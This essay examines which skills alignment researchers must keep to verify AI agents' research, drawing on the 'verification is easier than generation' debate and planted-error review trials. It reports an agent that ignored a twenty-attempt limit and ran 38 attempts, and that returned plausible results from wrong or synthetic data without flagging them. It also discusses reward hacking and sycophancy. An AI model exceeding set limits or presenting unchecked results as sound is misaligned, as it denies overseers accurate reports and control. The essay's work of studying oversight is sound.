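# Which research skills alignment researchers need to keep in order to check AI-produced work

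## What there is to check in AI-produced alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to find out whether they do. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a language model in a new way, or question an existing one, and measure how it behaves. AI agents (language models that write code, run it and act on the results over many steps) now do a large share of this work, and the people who used to do it spend more of their time checking whether the agents' work is correct.

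Generation means producing the work in the first place. Verification means deciding whether a finished piece of work is correct and supports its stated conclusion. Someone who generates a result learns a good deal that verification needs, almost by accident: which settings failed, which number looked odd, what the program does with a missing answer. Someone who gets the same result from an agent starts without that knowledge. What they have to catch is mostly honest error, along with conclusions that outrun the evidence and scores that went up for the wrong reason. (Deliberate sabotage by an AI system is a different danger and needs different defences.)

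### One study, step by step

Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. In an ordinary study, a team might think a new training method could reduce it and give an AI agent most of the work of testing the method.

The team's starting question can be too vague to test. If they ask whether the method makes the model "more honest", they can interpret almost any result as a yes.

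The researchers then need a measure. The agent might count how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. A model that never changes its answer, even when the user is right, would get a perfect score. Training that produced such a model would be a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the researchers wanted it to measure.

The result also needs a baseline, a simple or existing method that it must beat to mean anything. An obvious baseline here is a single line in the model's instructions telling it not to give way without a reason. An agent can omit this comparison or choose the wrong baseline. For *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, eleven published algorithms from fields such as network security and bioinformatics,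 and told it to beat each paper's reported results. In at least one of the papers, a rival method scored better than the paper's own, and the agent misidentified which row of the table it had to beat. The mistake was discovered only later. None of the eleven papers was an alignment study, but the steps are much the same.

Once the comparison is settled, the agent writes code and gathers data. A sound study ends with a held-out test, an evaluation on data that wasn't used to develop or choose the method. If a small coding error lets test questions leak into training, the program still runs and the score goes up. Suwannik's agent misidentified dataset files and used a synthetic dataset, and each time it returned plausible results without indicating that they needed checking.

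The next thing to check is the runs. Training is partly random, and a number called the random seed fixes the random choices, so runs with different seeds give different results. An agent that trains the model only once may report the result of a lucky seed. It may also test on too little data. In the network security case, Suwannik's agent calculated its success rate from 50 test networks, while the original paper used 200.

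Statistics should protect against luck, provided someone applies them. If the old model gives way on 82 of 200 questions and the new one on 74, chance could easily produce the gap. Repeated tries add to the problem, because a search that stops at the first success on a noisy measure will sometimes stop on a fluke. Suwannik's prompt allowed up to twenty attempts and told the agent to stop at the first one that beat the paper's result, so it stopped even when the gain was marginal. In one experiment, the agent had not done so after twenty attempts, and it ignored the limit and went on to 38.

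The last thing to check is the written conclusion, including any claims of novelty. A lower score for one model on one set of questions is easily overstated as "the method reduces sycophancy". In one of Suwannik's experiments, the agent wrote in its planning document that no earlier work in the area had used its technique. That may well be true, but only a proper literature search could confirm it, and Suwannik did not do one.

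Suwannik did not audit the code line by line or rerun it independently, so the list contains only the errors that happened to surface. On the other hand, the prompt asked for better performance and did not mention integrity checks. Suwannik thinks more precise instructions would prevent several of the failures, but worries more about errors that nobody thought to warn against in the prompt. The models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, are also some releases old.

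The set-up did help the checker in one way, because for every attempt the agent saved its script, its results and a note on what it had changed and why. A stored record like this, of what an agent ran, in what order and with what results, is called a research trace. Traces get long, so a person may use an audit agent, which is an AI system that searches the trace and answers the person's questions about it.

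### How much of the work agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026, the company's researchers increased their use of agents in every phase, though high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

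Agents' success at this work has risen quickly. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October they finished, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the rise may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. Performance is also uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

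Anthropic uses a different measure, estimating that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from broad instructions while a person supervises. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. The Rundown AI points out that these numbers rest partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason to treat them as rough.

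This evidence is about AI research in general, and there is less of it for alignment. But agents have run alignment experiments with little human help, including one on whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's supervision. In one week of July, about 12% of the computing power used for Anthropic's AI-driven research went to safety work, twice safety's share of the computing power for all of its AI research.

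Checking has not sped up as much as production. By June 2026 Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code and human review had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists, which found that AI saved the average respondent nearly seven hours a week and that respondents spent substantial time verifying its output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines the messages of 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat.

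A small error can affect many results when a model produces a lot of work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others.

Unlike mathematics, which has a standard of correctness, judging whether a research question deserves a month of work is a fuzzy task, meaning it has no clear criterion of success and competent experts may disagree. The OpenAI researchers who praised their agents' speed still criticised the agents' research judgment.

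### What Anthropic's staff delegated and what they kept

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of Claude Code sessions (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year before, and reported an average productivity gain of 50%. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Some took "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, while others took it to mean light oversight.

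The engineers gave Claude work that was easy to check, self-contained or dull, and simple jobs in areas they did not know well. One praised Claude for tasks where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Another sent "throwaway debug[ging] or research code" straight to Claude. Checking such code less carefully is sensible in a product company, but in an experimental study the research code produces the number in the conclusion, so the same habit would leave the most important part unread.

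They kept the high-level thinking and the design decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation, but even this division of work was changing. Between February and August 2025, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use, and the longest chain of actions Claude took without human input grew from about 10 to 21.

Several of them found that they drew on experience to supervise Claude. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior might have and only someone with experience would recognise as a problem. Anthropic sees a "paradox of supervision" here, because using Claude well requires supervising it, supervising it requires coding skill, and heavy use of Claude may erode that skill.

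The interviews suggest how the wearing away might happen. A person who hunts down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, and in doing so builds up a picture of how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the fault, and the picture never forms. One senior engineer felt fairly safe, having learned "the hard way" what a right answer looks like, but thought that someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep growing. Another worried less about losing the skill as such than about no longer being able to use AI safely. Some now and then do a task themselves that Claude could do, to stay sharp. (A later trial with people learning to code with AI tested part of this worry.)

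Others on the staff disagreed. One conceded that their skills were fading but said they "could come back if they ever needed to". Another had lost only minor abilities, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A third rejected the idea of getting rusty, saying it wrongly assumes that coding will go back to what it was before these models. Some compared the change to the arrival of high-level programming languages, which freed programmers from managing memory by hand. Few programmers want to do that again, though one engineer said that most of the profession had also lost its deep understanding of memory.

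These are good arguments against practising coding for its own sake, but they are weaker as a response to the worry about supervision. People who can no longer write a function find out as soon as they try, but they can stop noticing faulty ones without realising that they need to relearn the skill. The comparison with programming languages is also looser than it looks, since a compiler applies fixed rules that many users have already tested, while an agent writes new code for each new experiment.

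The survey has clear limits as evidence. Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered posts on internal channels and 64 answered direct messages sent to 207 people, so those with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to take part. They gave their answers to their employer, under their own names, and partly from memory of the year before. The best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, several generations behind those of late 2026. The 0 to 20% figure therefore describes one company in the summer of 2025. The paradox does not depend on that figure, and better agents, if anything, make it worse, because they leave people less work to practise on.

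### When a skill is load-bearing

Researchers can't keep every skill in practice, and they don't need to. The skills that matter are those whose loss would let through errors that no other check catches. A skill belongs in this group if it meets four conditions.

1. Errors of the kind it detects occur in AI-produced work.
2. Other checks miss them.
3. People who have the skill catch them.
4. People cannot borrow the skill from an AI system, because the system is likely to make the same mistake.

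The first condition needs regular rechecking because a new model may stop making an old error. The second excludes many errors, such as a program crash, that people can spot without being experts. It doesn't exclude an error like loading the wrong dataset file, because the program still runs to the end and prints a result.

The third condition may not hold, and the direct way to test it is a planted-error study, in which experimenters insert known errors into a paper or code and count how many a reviewer finds. If trained people miss most of them, practising the skill in its present form gives very little protection, and the field needs another safeguard.

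The fourth is the hardest to judge. A second AI system is a useful checker to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. An audit agent can quickly find the line in a research trace where the program loaded its data. But if that was the wrong data for the question, the audit agent may miss the problem for the same reason the first agent did.

If a skill meets all four conditions, people need to be able to exercise it unassisted, without an AI system supplying the answer or the judgement. If it meets the first three but an AI system can dependably do part of the checking, people can exercise it with AI help, though they must still know enough to ask the right questions and weigh the answers. People can hand a task over to AI if errors hardly ever occur or an automatic check reliably finds them. In the sycophancy study, formatting the table of results is such a task. Tracing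 how the test questions got into the training data looks like work for a person with an audit agent. A person may need to be able to notice alone that the measure rewards stubbornness.

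## Does checking work take less skill than producing it?

Spotting that a measure rewards stubbornness takes some skill, but perhaps far less than designing and running the sycophancy study. If checking is generally the easier part of research, people can lose much of what they knew and still catch the agents' errors. Alignment researchers have argued about this for years, usually under the slogan "verification is easier than generation". Some of the arguments draw on computer science and others on everyday examples such as fridges. A fair amount of the disagreement comes from people using "easier" in different senses.

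### The case that checking is easier

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system that does alignment research, so that people could stop producing most of it and evaluate it instead. This saves effort only if evaluating research takes less effort than producing it, and Leike thinks evaluation is easier in most fields. His examples are that millions of people who could never play professional football can tell which team is winning and which moves are good, and that anyone can compare two smartphones, including how they feel in the hand, without knowing how to build one. Employers also can't spend as many hours assessing an employee's work as the employee spends doing it. Leike argues that if these shorter assessments carried no information, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and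 companies that didn't bother with them would do better.

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, put it more strongly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk who doubts that people could verify an AI system's contributions to alignment. Christiano replied that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gave no examples there, and he says he states most of the points in his list without argument, so readers have to judge the claim from what they know of such work.

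Leike also appeals to complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. Suppose a logical formula contains 60 variables, each either true or false, and we want to know whether any combination makes the formula true. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion, and no known method is fast on every formula of this kind. But if someone supplies a combination that works, a computer can confirm it by reading the formula once.

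Questions with this property make up the class NP. More exactly, a yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if it has a checking procedure *V* such that, for every question *x*, the answer is yes exactly when *V*(*x*, *w*) accepts for some string *w*. The running time of *V* and the length of *w* may grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of *x*. The string *w*, which in the example is the working combination, is called a certificate. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve within the same kind of time limit without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they do, then for some problems a certificate is quick to check but there is no quick way to find one.

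Leike lists exceptions himself. It is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a scribble is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether a file contains an encrypted picture of a dog. Buyers of food supplements can't measure what is in the pills without a laboratory, and many supplements don't contain what the label promises. He also grants that none of his examples proves anything about alignment research. But he argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, research by humans alone would be in trouble too, because a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anybody else.

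### Wentworth's objections

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, finds the appeal to NP close to circular. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so believing that P and NP differ just means believing that some of these problems have solutions that are hard to find. That belief has no bearing on problems outside NP, and Wentworth thinks most real problems are outside it.

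In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth takes the purchase of a fridge. He can't write down a test that a fridge passes only if it is the best one for him, because he doesn't understand his own long-term values well enough. Nor can he tell from a single paper whether a certain protein really drives inflammation during skull surgery. He could look for signs of manipulated statistics, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to settle the matter. (A commenter pointed out that choosing a fridge isn't a computational problem of any class until somebody specifies what makes a fridge good. That seems right, and it means complexity theory can't help Wentworth either. The checker lacks a criterion, or lacks data, and a faster computer supplies neither.)

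Wentworth also gives a case where producing is easier than checking. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and then stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. The producer can choose a program that is simple to understand, while the checker has to deal with any program they are given. Programmers face a similar problem when they review code, because they can write their own with techniques they know well, but a colleague's code may use techniques they would never have chosen.

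Wentworth also disputes that buyers, the usual example of people who can check what they can't make, do this well. He thinks that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a defect that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He missed it in the shop because he didn't know to look for it. For example, a chair and a screen at the wrong heights give their owner a sore neck hours later, when the cause is no longer obvious. Since buyers don't pay for improvements they can't see, manufacturers have little reason to make them. One reply was that closer study of popular products mostly turns up clever details the buyer had missed. Still, Leike describes the same mechanism as Wentworth in the case of supplements, and they mainly disagree about how much of the world resembles the supplement market.

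### The client who cannot tell

In alignment, this becomes an argument about the client who commissions the research. Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent. On a flat sheet, no more than two lines can all be perpendicular to one another. The expert tries to explain this, but the client takes the explanation to mean that the job is possible in principle.

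The client in the sketch causes problems before any work starts, because he doesn't know enough to make a sensible request. Wentworth says the sketch is still too optimistic, because it gives the client a competent and honest expert. Picking out such a person takes some expertise. With an AI system, the equivalent of hiring is deciding which behaviour to train or prompt, and someone who can't distinguish good writing about alignment from confident nonsense will reward both.

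After delivery, the client doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. Engineers normally make up for what they don't know by trying something, seeing what fails and fixing it, but that doesn't work when the client doesn't see the failure.

Wentworth illustrates this with a user who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer. The colleague's finding is correct, but nobody considers that a prediction of likely text is no evidence of whether the plan is good. Wentworth guesses that at least 30% of the people who want to hand alignment over to AI would catch this mistake, but he expects real ones to be subtler. The example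 is dated because it assumes a model of the GPT-3 generation that does little except continue text, but researchers could draw an unsupported conclusion from a sound measurement of any model.

Wentworth considers whether better interfaces might help. Pilots of one aircraft are said to have kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the one for the flaps, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the gear lever. But a designer has to know which mistakes to prevent, so someone still needs the expertise. The better remedy is a client who knows more, and Wentworth thinks even partial knowledge gives some protection. A boss who had thought about ways a model can go wrong other than deception would be somewhat more likely to spot the error, though by no means certain to.

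### Sending work back, and buying what one cannot make

The halting example is much less convincing if the checker can refuse a program. A checker who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. Whether that program ever stops is a deep question, but the checker can avoid it by asking for a simpler program.

A researcher can also ask for evidence along with the product. If someone multiplies two 200-digit primes, a checker who sees only the result has no known quick way to tell that it is the product of exactly two primes. If the checker also gets the primes, a computer can confirm it in moments. Similarly, a researcher can refuse a tangled analysis from an agent and ask for a short script that recomputes the main result from the model's raw answers. This is good practice, and it is easy with agents because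 they readily rewrite their work.

Sending back code that is hard to follow doesn't catch errors the reviewer fails to notice, though. A reviewer can follow every line and still be wrongly satisfied. In the sycophancy study, a model still scores better for being stubborn, even if the code is short and the script reproduces the number exactly.

Another reply to Wentworth is that his argument would rule out most of the modern economy. No chief executive could design every part of a phone or an airliner, yet both work. Governments and companies can even buy things that nobody on their staff knows how to make, as long as success is easy to see. President Kennedy couldn't have designed a moon rocket, but he could easily have recognised a moon landing. Developers needed years of specialised knowledge to make mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, but an ordinary clinical trial was enough to show that they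 worked.

These examples are persuasive, but they often depend on more expertise than they suggest. A government can easily read the result of a clinical trial because statisticians and doctors worked out long ago how to run one. Patients can't judge a doctor's treatment very well, but other doctors can. Buyers also do worse when what they're buying isn't standardised. Suppose a small business owner hires someone to write an app for keeping track of customers. He will notice if the app is slow and full of bugs, but he probably can't tell beforehand which programmer would do better, and he can't afford to have the app built five times to find out.

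Alignment also lacks a clear final test of success, such as a moon landing. In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a reader contrasts research on making AI systems more capable, which developers can ultimately judge by revenue, with alignment research, which only fallible human judgement can assess. The claim about alignment research is too strong for individual experiments, many of which have clear results, but it fits the larger question of whether a new and more capable system is safe to use.

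Leike's fallback argument has a weakness, which is that people can be too easily convinced. A field in which nobody could recognise good work would indeed be stuck with or without AI, but a field can also share ideas efficiently while accepting many bad ones. Cryptographers, for example, have accepted many informal security arguments that later turned out to be flawed.

### "Easier" and "easy"

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim. The claim is that checking is easier than producing, and Wentworth's household goods show only that checking isn't easy. For Shah, a fridge's hidden flaws would count against the claim only if building a better fridge were easier than noticing them. Mark Xu, in the same discussion, criticized Wentworth for moving from the claim that some properties are hard to verify to the much stronger claim that most of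 the important ones are. Christiano himself apparently doesn't think that checking is easy in general. According to one reply under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he thinks it's hard to judge whether a job candidate is any good.

Wentworth answered that he doesn't need the bold claim. If a system needs a certain property to be safe and nobody can check for it, people can't safely delegate producing it, however easy the other properties are to check. One possible example he gives is whether a system's concept of "human" extends to new situations the way ours does.

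Shah is right about the slogan, but someone deciding which skills to keep also needs to know how much skill checking takes. A study might take less skill to check than to produce but still more than the checker has, and then the checker misses the errors.

### Confirming a solution and ruling out flaws

People on both sides of this question use examples from software. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike describes a language model that writes an entire code base, far too much for a person to search for subtle bugs. If a second model identifies a line and an input on which that line does the wrong thing, the person can check it. Wentworth's example is a client who receives a large piece of code from a contractor and wants to know that it does what he wants and has no security holes. Even a mathematical proof that the code meets a specification would not show that the specification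 describes what he wants.

Leike's reviewer has to confirm that a particular flaw exists, and Wentworth's client has to establish that no flaw does. In the language of NP, a flaw is a certificate for the answer "yes, this work is faulty". "There is a flaw" means that some *f* exists which breaks the work, and someone can simply exhibit *f*. "There is no flaw" means that every possible *f* fails to break it, and in general no single short item shows that. The logical formula behaves the same way. One combination proves that a solution exists, but there is no known short proof, covering every formula, that no combination works. (Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class co-NP, and most complexity theorists believe that it differs from NP.)

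Finding, confirming and repairing flaws improves a study but doesn't show that it is sound. Suppose a study contains five serious errors, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, yet a reviewer with this record has confirmed many errors and may feel somewhat confident. Experience also makes confirmation look easier than it is, because errors that people recognise once someone points them out become well-known examples, while errors that people fail to recognise even then leave no record.

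Leike proposes going further by sorting tasks into levels. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks by themselves. They can evaluate level-two tasks with the help of an AI assistant trained only on level-one tasks, level-three tasks with an assistant trained on level-two tasks, and so on. Finding a bug and proving that it is real might be a level-one task, which would put writing the whole code base on level two, provided the assistant finds all the bugs. Leike thinks level-two alignment research would already be very valuable, since it would be free of any flaw that a person could confirm after someone pointed it out. He also says that nobody knows how to tell which level a task is on, and therefore when to trust the assistant. He suspects that people already evaluate higher-level tasks badly, and wonders whether anyone has a good way of judging economic policy.

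### Less time or less skill

Leike's best evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that once had separate committees judge the same papers. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, while four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the highest-rated papers 94% of the time.

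Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), so the 77% agreement is modestly better than chance. Committees can also agree and be wrong, because they can miss the same flaws. Even so, the reviewers clearly learned something in about an eightieth of the time it took to write the paper.

But NeurIPS reviewers are mostly people who write such papers. They can read a paper in three hours because they have spent years running experiments and know which comparisons authors tend to leave out. The experiment shows that experts check work faster than they produce it, but not whether the same is true of people who have stopped producing it or never learned to. The researchers who had agents run the experiment on weak supervision of strong models also remarked on how little time checking took, but they are specialists too.

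A football spectator needs little skill to tell who is winning because the scoreboard shows it. Without the scoreboard, he would have to judge the play himself. Leike acknowledges a similar difficulty in chess, where anyone can count the pieces but assessing a position well can be hard. Checking can take less time and less skill than producing the work when something external, such as a scoreboard, settles the result. Otherwise, checking may still be quicker, but the checker needs enough knowledge to judge the work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if someone split the task into small parts and AI systems debated the relevant points in front of them.

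The skill required also depends on how much of the plan the checker is judging. A programmer in the discussion of Wentworth's post said he gets lost when a colleague takes over halfway through a piece of coding, but if the colleague finishes the whole feature, he can review it much faster than he could have written it. He said it is harder to judge whether the feature was the right one to build, because that depends on the plan for the project, and harder still to judge whether the project was right for the company.

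Leike also doubts that checking is easier when the reviewer gets no feedback from the world. Reviewing code is usually quicker than writing it, partly because the reviewer can run it. Leike says that if the reviewer can't run the code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. Someone reviewing an alignment study with a conclusion about models that don't exist yet has a similar problem, because they can run the study's code but can't test the conclusion on those models.

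### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some work aims to raise a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text, and people mainly check whether it went up. In what he calls normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret the result and what new predictions follow from it. In conceptual research, people have no experiment or formal proof to settle the question when they need to judge it, so they rely on thought and argument. These categories don't depend on how hard it was to come up with the idea. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

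Alignment research includes all three. A project by Anthropic in August 2026 shows how far the first can go. AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy, and benchmarks measured their success. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score with the method − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score).

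A method that raises a score from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes three quarters of the gap to a perfect score. The agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers. Besides measuring the score, the study's researchers audited the resulting model in longer conversations and tried the method on a model 4.5 times as large. Deciding that these tests were necessary, and what a failure would have meant, is part of normal science.

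Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking normal science, because people have a good record of doing so. Scientists repeatedly test their ideas against data, and mathematics gives them a second check. Fields progress more slowly where experiments are hard, as with the human brain or a national economy. Alignment researchers are well placed by this standard, because they can observe a model's behaviour and internal workings, change either, and rerun the experiment at computer speed. For example, they found through such experiments that a model trained to write insecure code can start behaving badly in unrelated conversations.

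Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual work, where disagreements can last for generations. In alignment, this work includes describing how a future system might cause harm, assessing strategies that nobody can test yet, and combining varied evidence into a case that a system is safe. He assumes that a full solution to alignment will need such work. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI system that can do alignment research as well as the best people won't require big conceptual advances first, though he thinks even a safety case for that system would be partly conceptual.

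He proposes using the checkable research to improve the checking of the rest. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities reach the same results with the model's help. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. These are good experiments, but each depends on someone who already knows the right answer. Researchers would still have to judge how well the findings apply to questions whose answers nobody knows.

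A single study can contain all three kinds of work. In the sycophancy study, a program can confirm that the score fell. Testing whether the training caused the fall, and whether it would happen again with other questions, is normal science. Judging whether a model that stops giving way has become more honest, and whether that matters for much stronger models, is at least partly conceptual. A person who confirms only that the score fell leaves the other two kinds of work unchecked, and may well be repeating a check an agent has already done.

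### Trusting the researcher instead of grading the research

When people can't evaluate work themselves, they often believe it because they trust whoever did it. Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader can assess a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, or by looking at the authors' reputations and the review it went through. People usually combine the two. For example, a detective believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because most people couldn't invent one. The alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were able to invent it.

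Researchers already have a lot of this evidence about process when they work with human colleagues. They know from long acquaintance that a colleague is mostly trying to get things right, so they need to check only for ordinary mistakes. They know less about an agent's habits, so they have to rely more on the output to judge its work. Carlsmith suggests studying those habits directly. For example, if people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level, test it on the second, and use the result to estimate how it will do on the third.

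In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer responds to the worry that people who don't know how to do a piece of research will train an AI system to repeat their own bad ideas. He proposes grading how agents change their minds. Graders would judge whether an agent responds sensibly to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. They would avoid topics on which they already have strong views, so they might ask how student loan policy affects university enrolment, but not about gun control. Clymer compares the graders to the sweepers in curling, who guide a stone that is already moving. For a hard decision, such as whether to release a model, the developer would consult a group of agents trained in slightly different ways, which would do months' worth of research and debate and return a combined answer.

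Clymer argues that deferring to the agents is no worse than deferring to the best human researchers, even on work that nobody can grade, if the agents can improve their beliefs as well as those researchers can and would report their findings as faithfully. To test the first premise, he suggests training agents only on material up to 2020, then seeing whether they can forecast later events and make later discoveries, including those in alignment research. He leaves the second premise as a condition. He warns that agents may turn out very sycophantic by default, because training that rewards reasoning for looking good to people will also reward flattery, and that developers would first have to rule this out.

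The held-out test is a strong idea, but it tests less than the argument needs. Its answer key can include only those discoveries from 2020 to 2025 that people have since recognised as discoveries. An agent that rediscovers them has shown that it can reach conclusions the field is able to check, but the decision about whether to release a new model may depend on conclusions the field can't check.

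Readers of Clymer's post objected that he had misunderstood the worry. They feared work with subtle faults that is hard to tell from good work, since obviously bad research is easy to discard. One commenter reported that finding and fixing a model's errors in mathematics or unusual code felt slower than starting from scratch. Clymer answered that agents that really try to improve their work will find such faults to the extent that people would.

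*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents could lead people to a badly wrong safety assessment even if the agents aren't trying to undermine the research. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways, so agents that learn from human data and human approval will make systematic errors that people don't notice. The assessment can be wrong even if each separate finding is correct, for instance because several findings share a hidden weakness. Human researchers make errors on fuzzy tasks too, but according to the authors' online summary, the agents' errors will probably be harder to identify, partly because training pushes agents towards work that humans approve of more strongly than anything pushes human researchers.

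This doesn't overturn Clymer's conclusion, but it makes its condition much harder to meet. To be trustworthy, the agents must be sincere, and their mistakes must also be no harder to detect than those of a good human researcher. Establishing the second point requires the comparisons that are difficult on fuzzy tasks. Clymer's graders also need some understanding of causal inference. They may not need to know the effect of loan policy on enrolment, but they do need to see that enrolment could have risen for some other reason. Otherwise they can't tell a good response to evidence from one that is merely fluent.

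Agents can be useful long before anyone defers to them. One commenter on Clymer's post estimated that agents that could do a week's machine learning work, even with no interesting ideas of their own, could speed up safety research five to ten times. Leike's more recent *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after he moved to Anthropic, is compatible with this. He reports that Claude writes almost all the research code and does most of the transcript reading, and adds that fuzzy tasks such as research taste might become the bottleneck.

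### Which skills each view would keep

If Leike and Christiano are right, researchers can stop producing much of the work themselves. They still need to be able to follow a criticism, find the line of code or step in the argument it refers to, and decide whether the criticism is correct. They also need to know how often their checking fails. To measure this, Leike recommends a randomised form of planted-error study, an idea he credits to another researcher. Reviewers, working with or without an AI assistant, see either an original answer or a flawed version of it and have to say which one they have. Designing such a trial without giving the flaw away is a separate skill.

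Wentworth's view suggests that researchers need to know the subject, especially its difficult parts, where they learn which questions to ask. It doesn't imply that everyone must keep writing routine code. He advises studying how aligning much more capable systems could fail, which is different from staying practised in every technique that works on present ones. He also expects partial understanding to help in proportion to how much a person understands, so a researcher who can't master the whole field still has good reason to learn some of it.

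Carlsmith's classification suggests that some kinds of research need more human skill to check than others. Software can do the checking when it only involves comparing two scores. For normal science, people need experimental design and statistics, and can use AI help where they have measured how well it works. They have to rely most on their own judgement for conceptual questions, where a shared mistake is least likely to be corrected. Clymer would have people grade far fewer conclusions, but they would need to be good at weighing evidence and at building a held-out test whose answers haven't leaked.

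Most of these positions require someone to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out. An audit agent could explain in two sentences why the sycophancy measure rewards stubbornness, and almost any reader would then agree. If no agent does, the reviewer has to spot the problem alone.

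## How many errors people find alone and with AI checkers

Planted-error studies measure how often reviewers spot a problem that nobody has pointed out. Medical journals ran them long before AI agents wrote research papers.

### What human reviewers catch

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, in which 607 reviewers received the same three papers. The experimenters had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

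Journals usually ask several people to review a paper, but together they can still miss many errors. If three reviewers each found 30% of the errors independently, they would miss 0.7³, or about 34%, between them. Real reviewers tend to find the same errors, so together they would miss more than this. In all three papers, reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. They were particularly likely to miss errors to do with the context of the study.

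In the same trial, the experimenters randomly assigned reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-teaching package, or no training. On the next paper, the trained groups found about three of the nine major errors and the untrained group about two. Six months later, there was no sign of a benefit. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers ten randomised trials. Its result on error detection comes from a single trial of 418 reviewers, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane rates the evidence for even this small difference as low-certainty.

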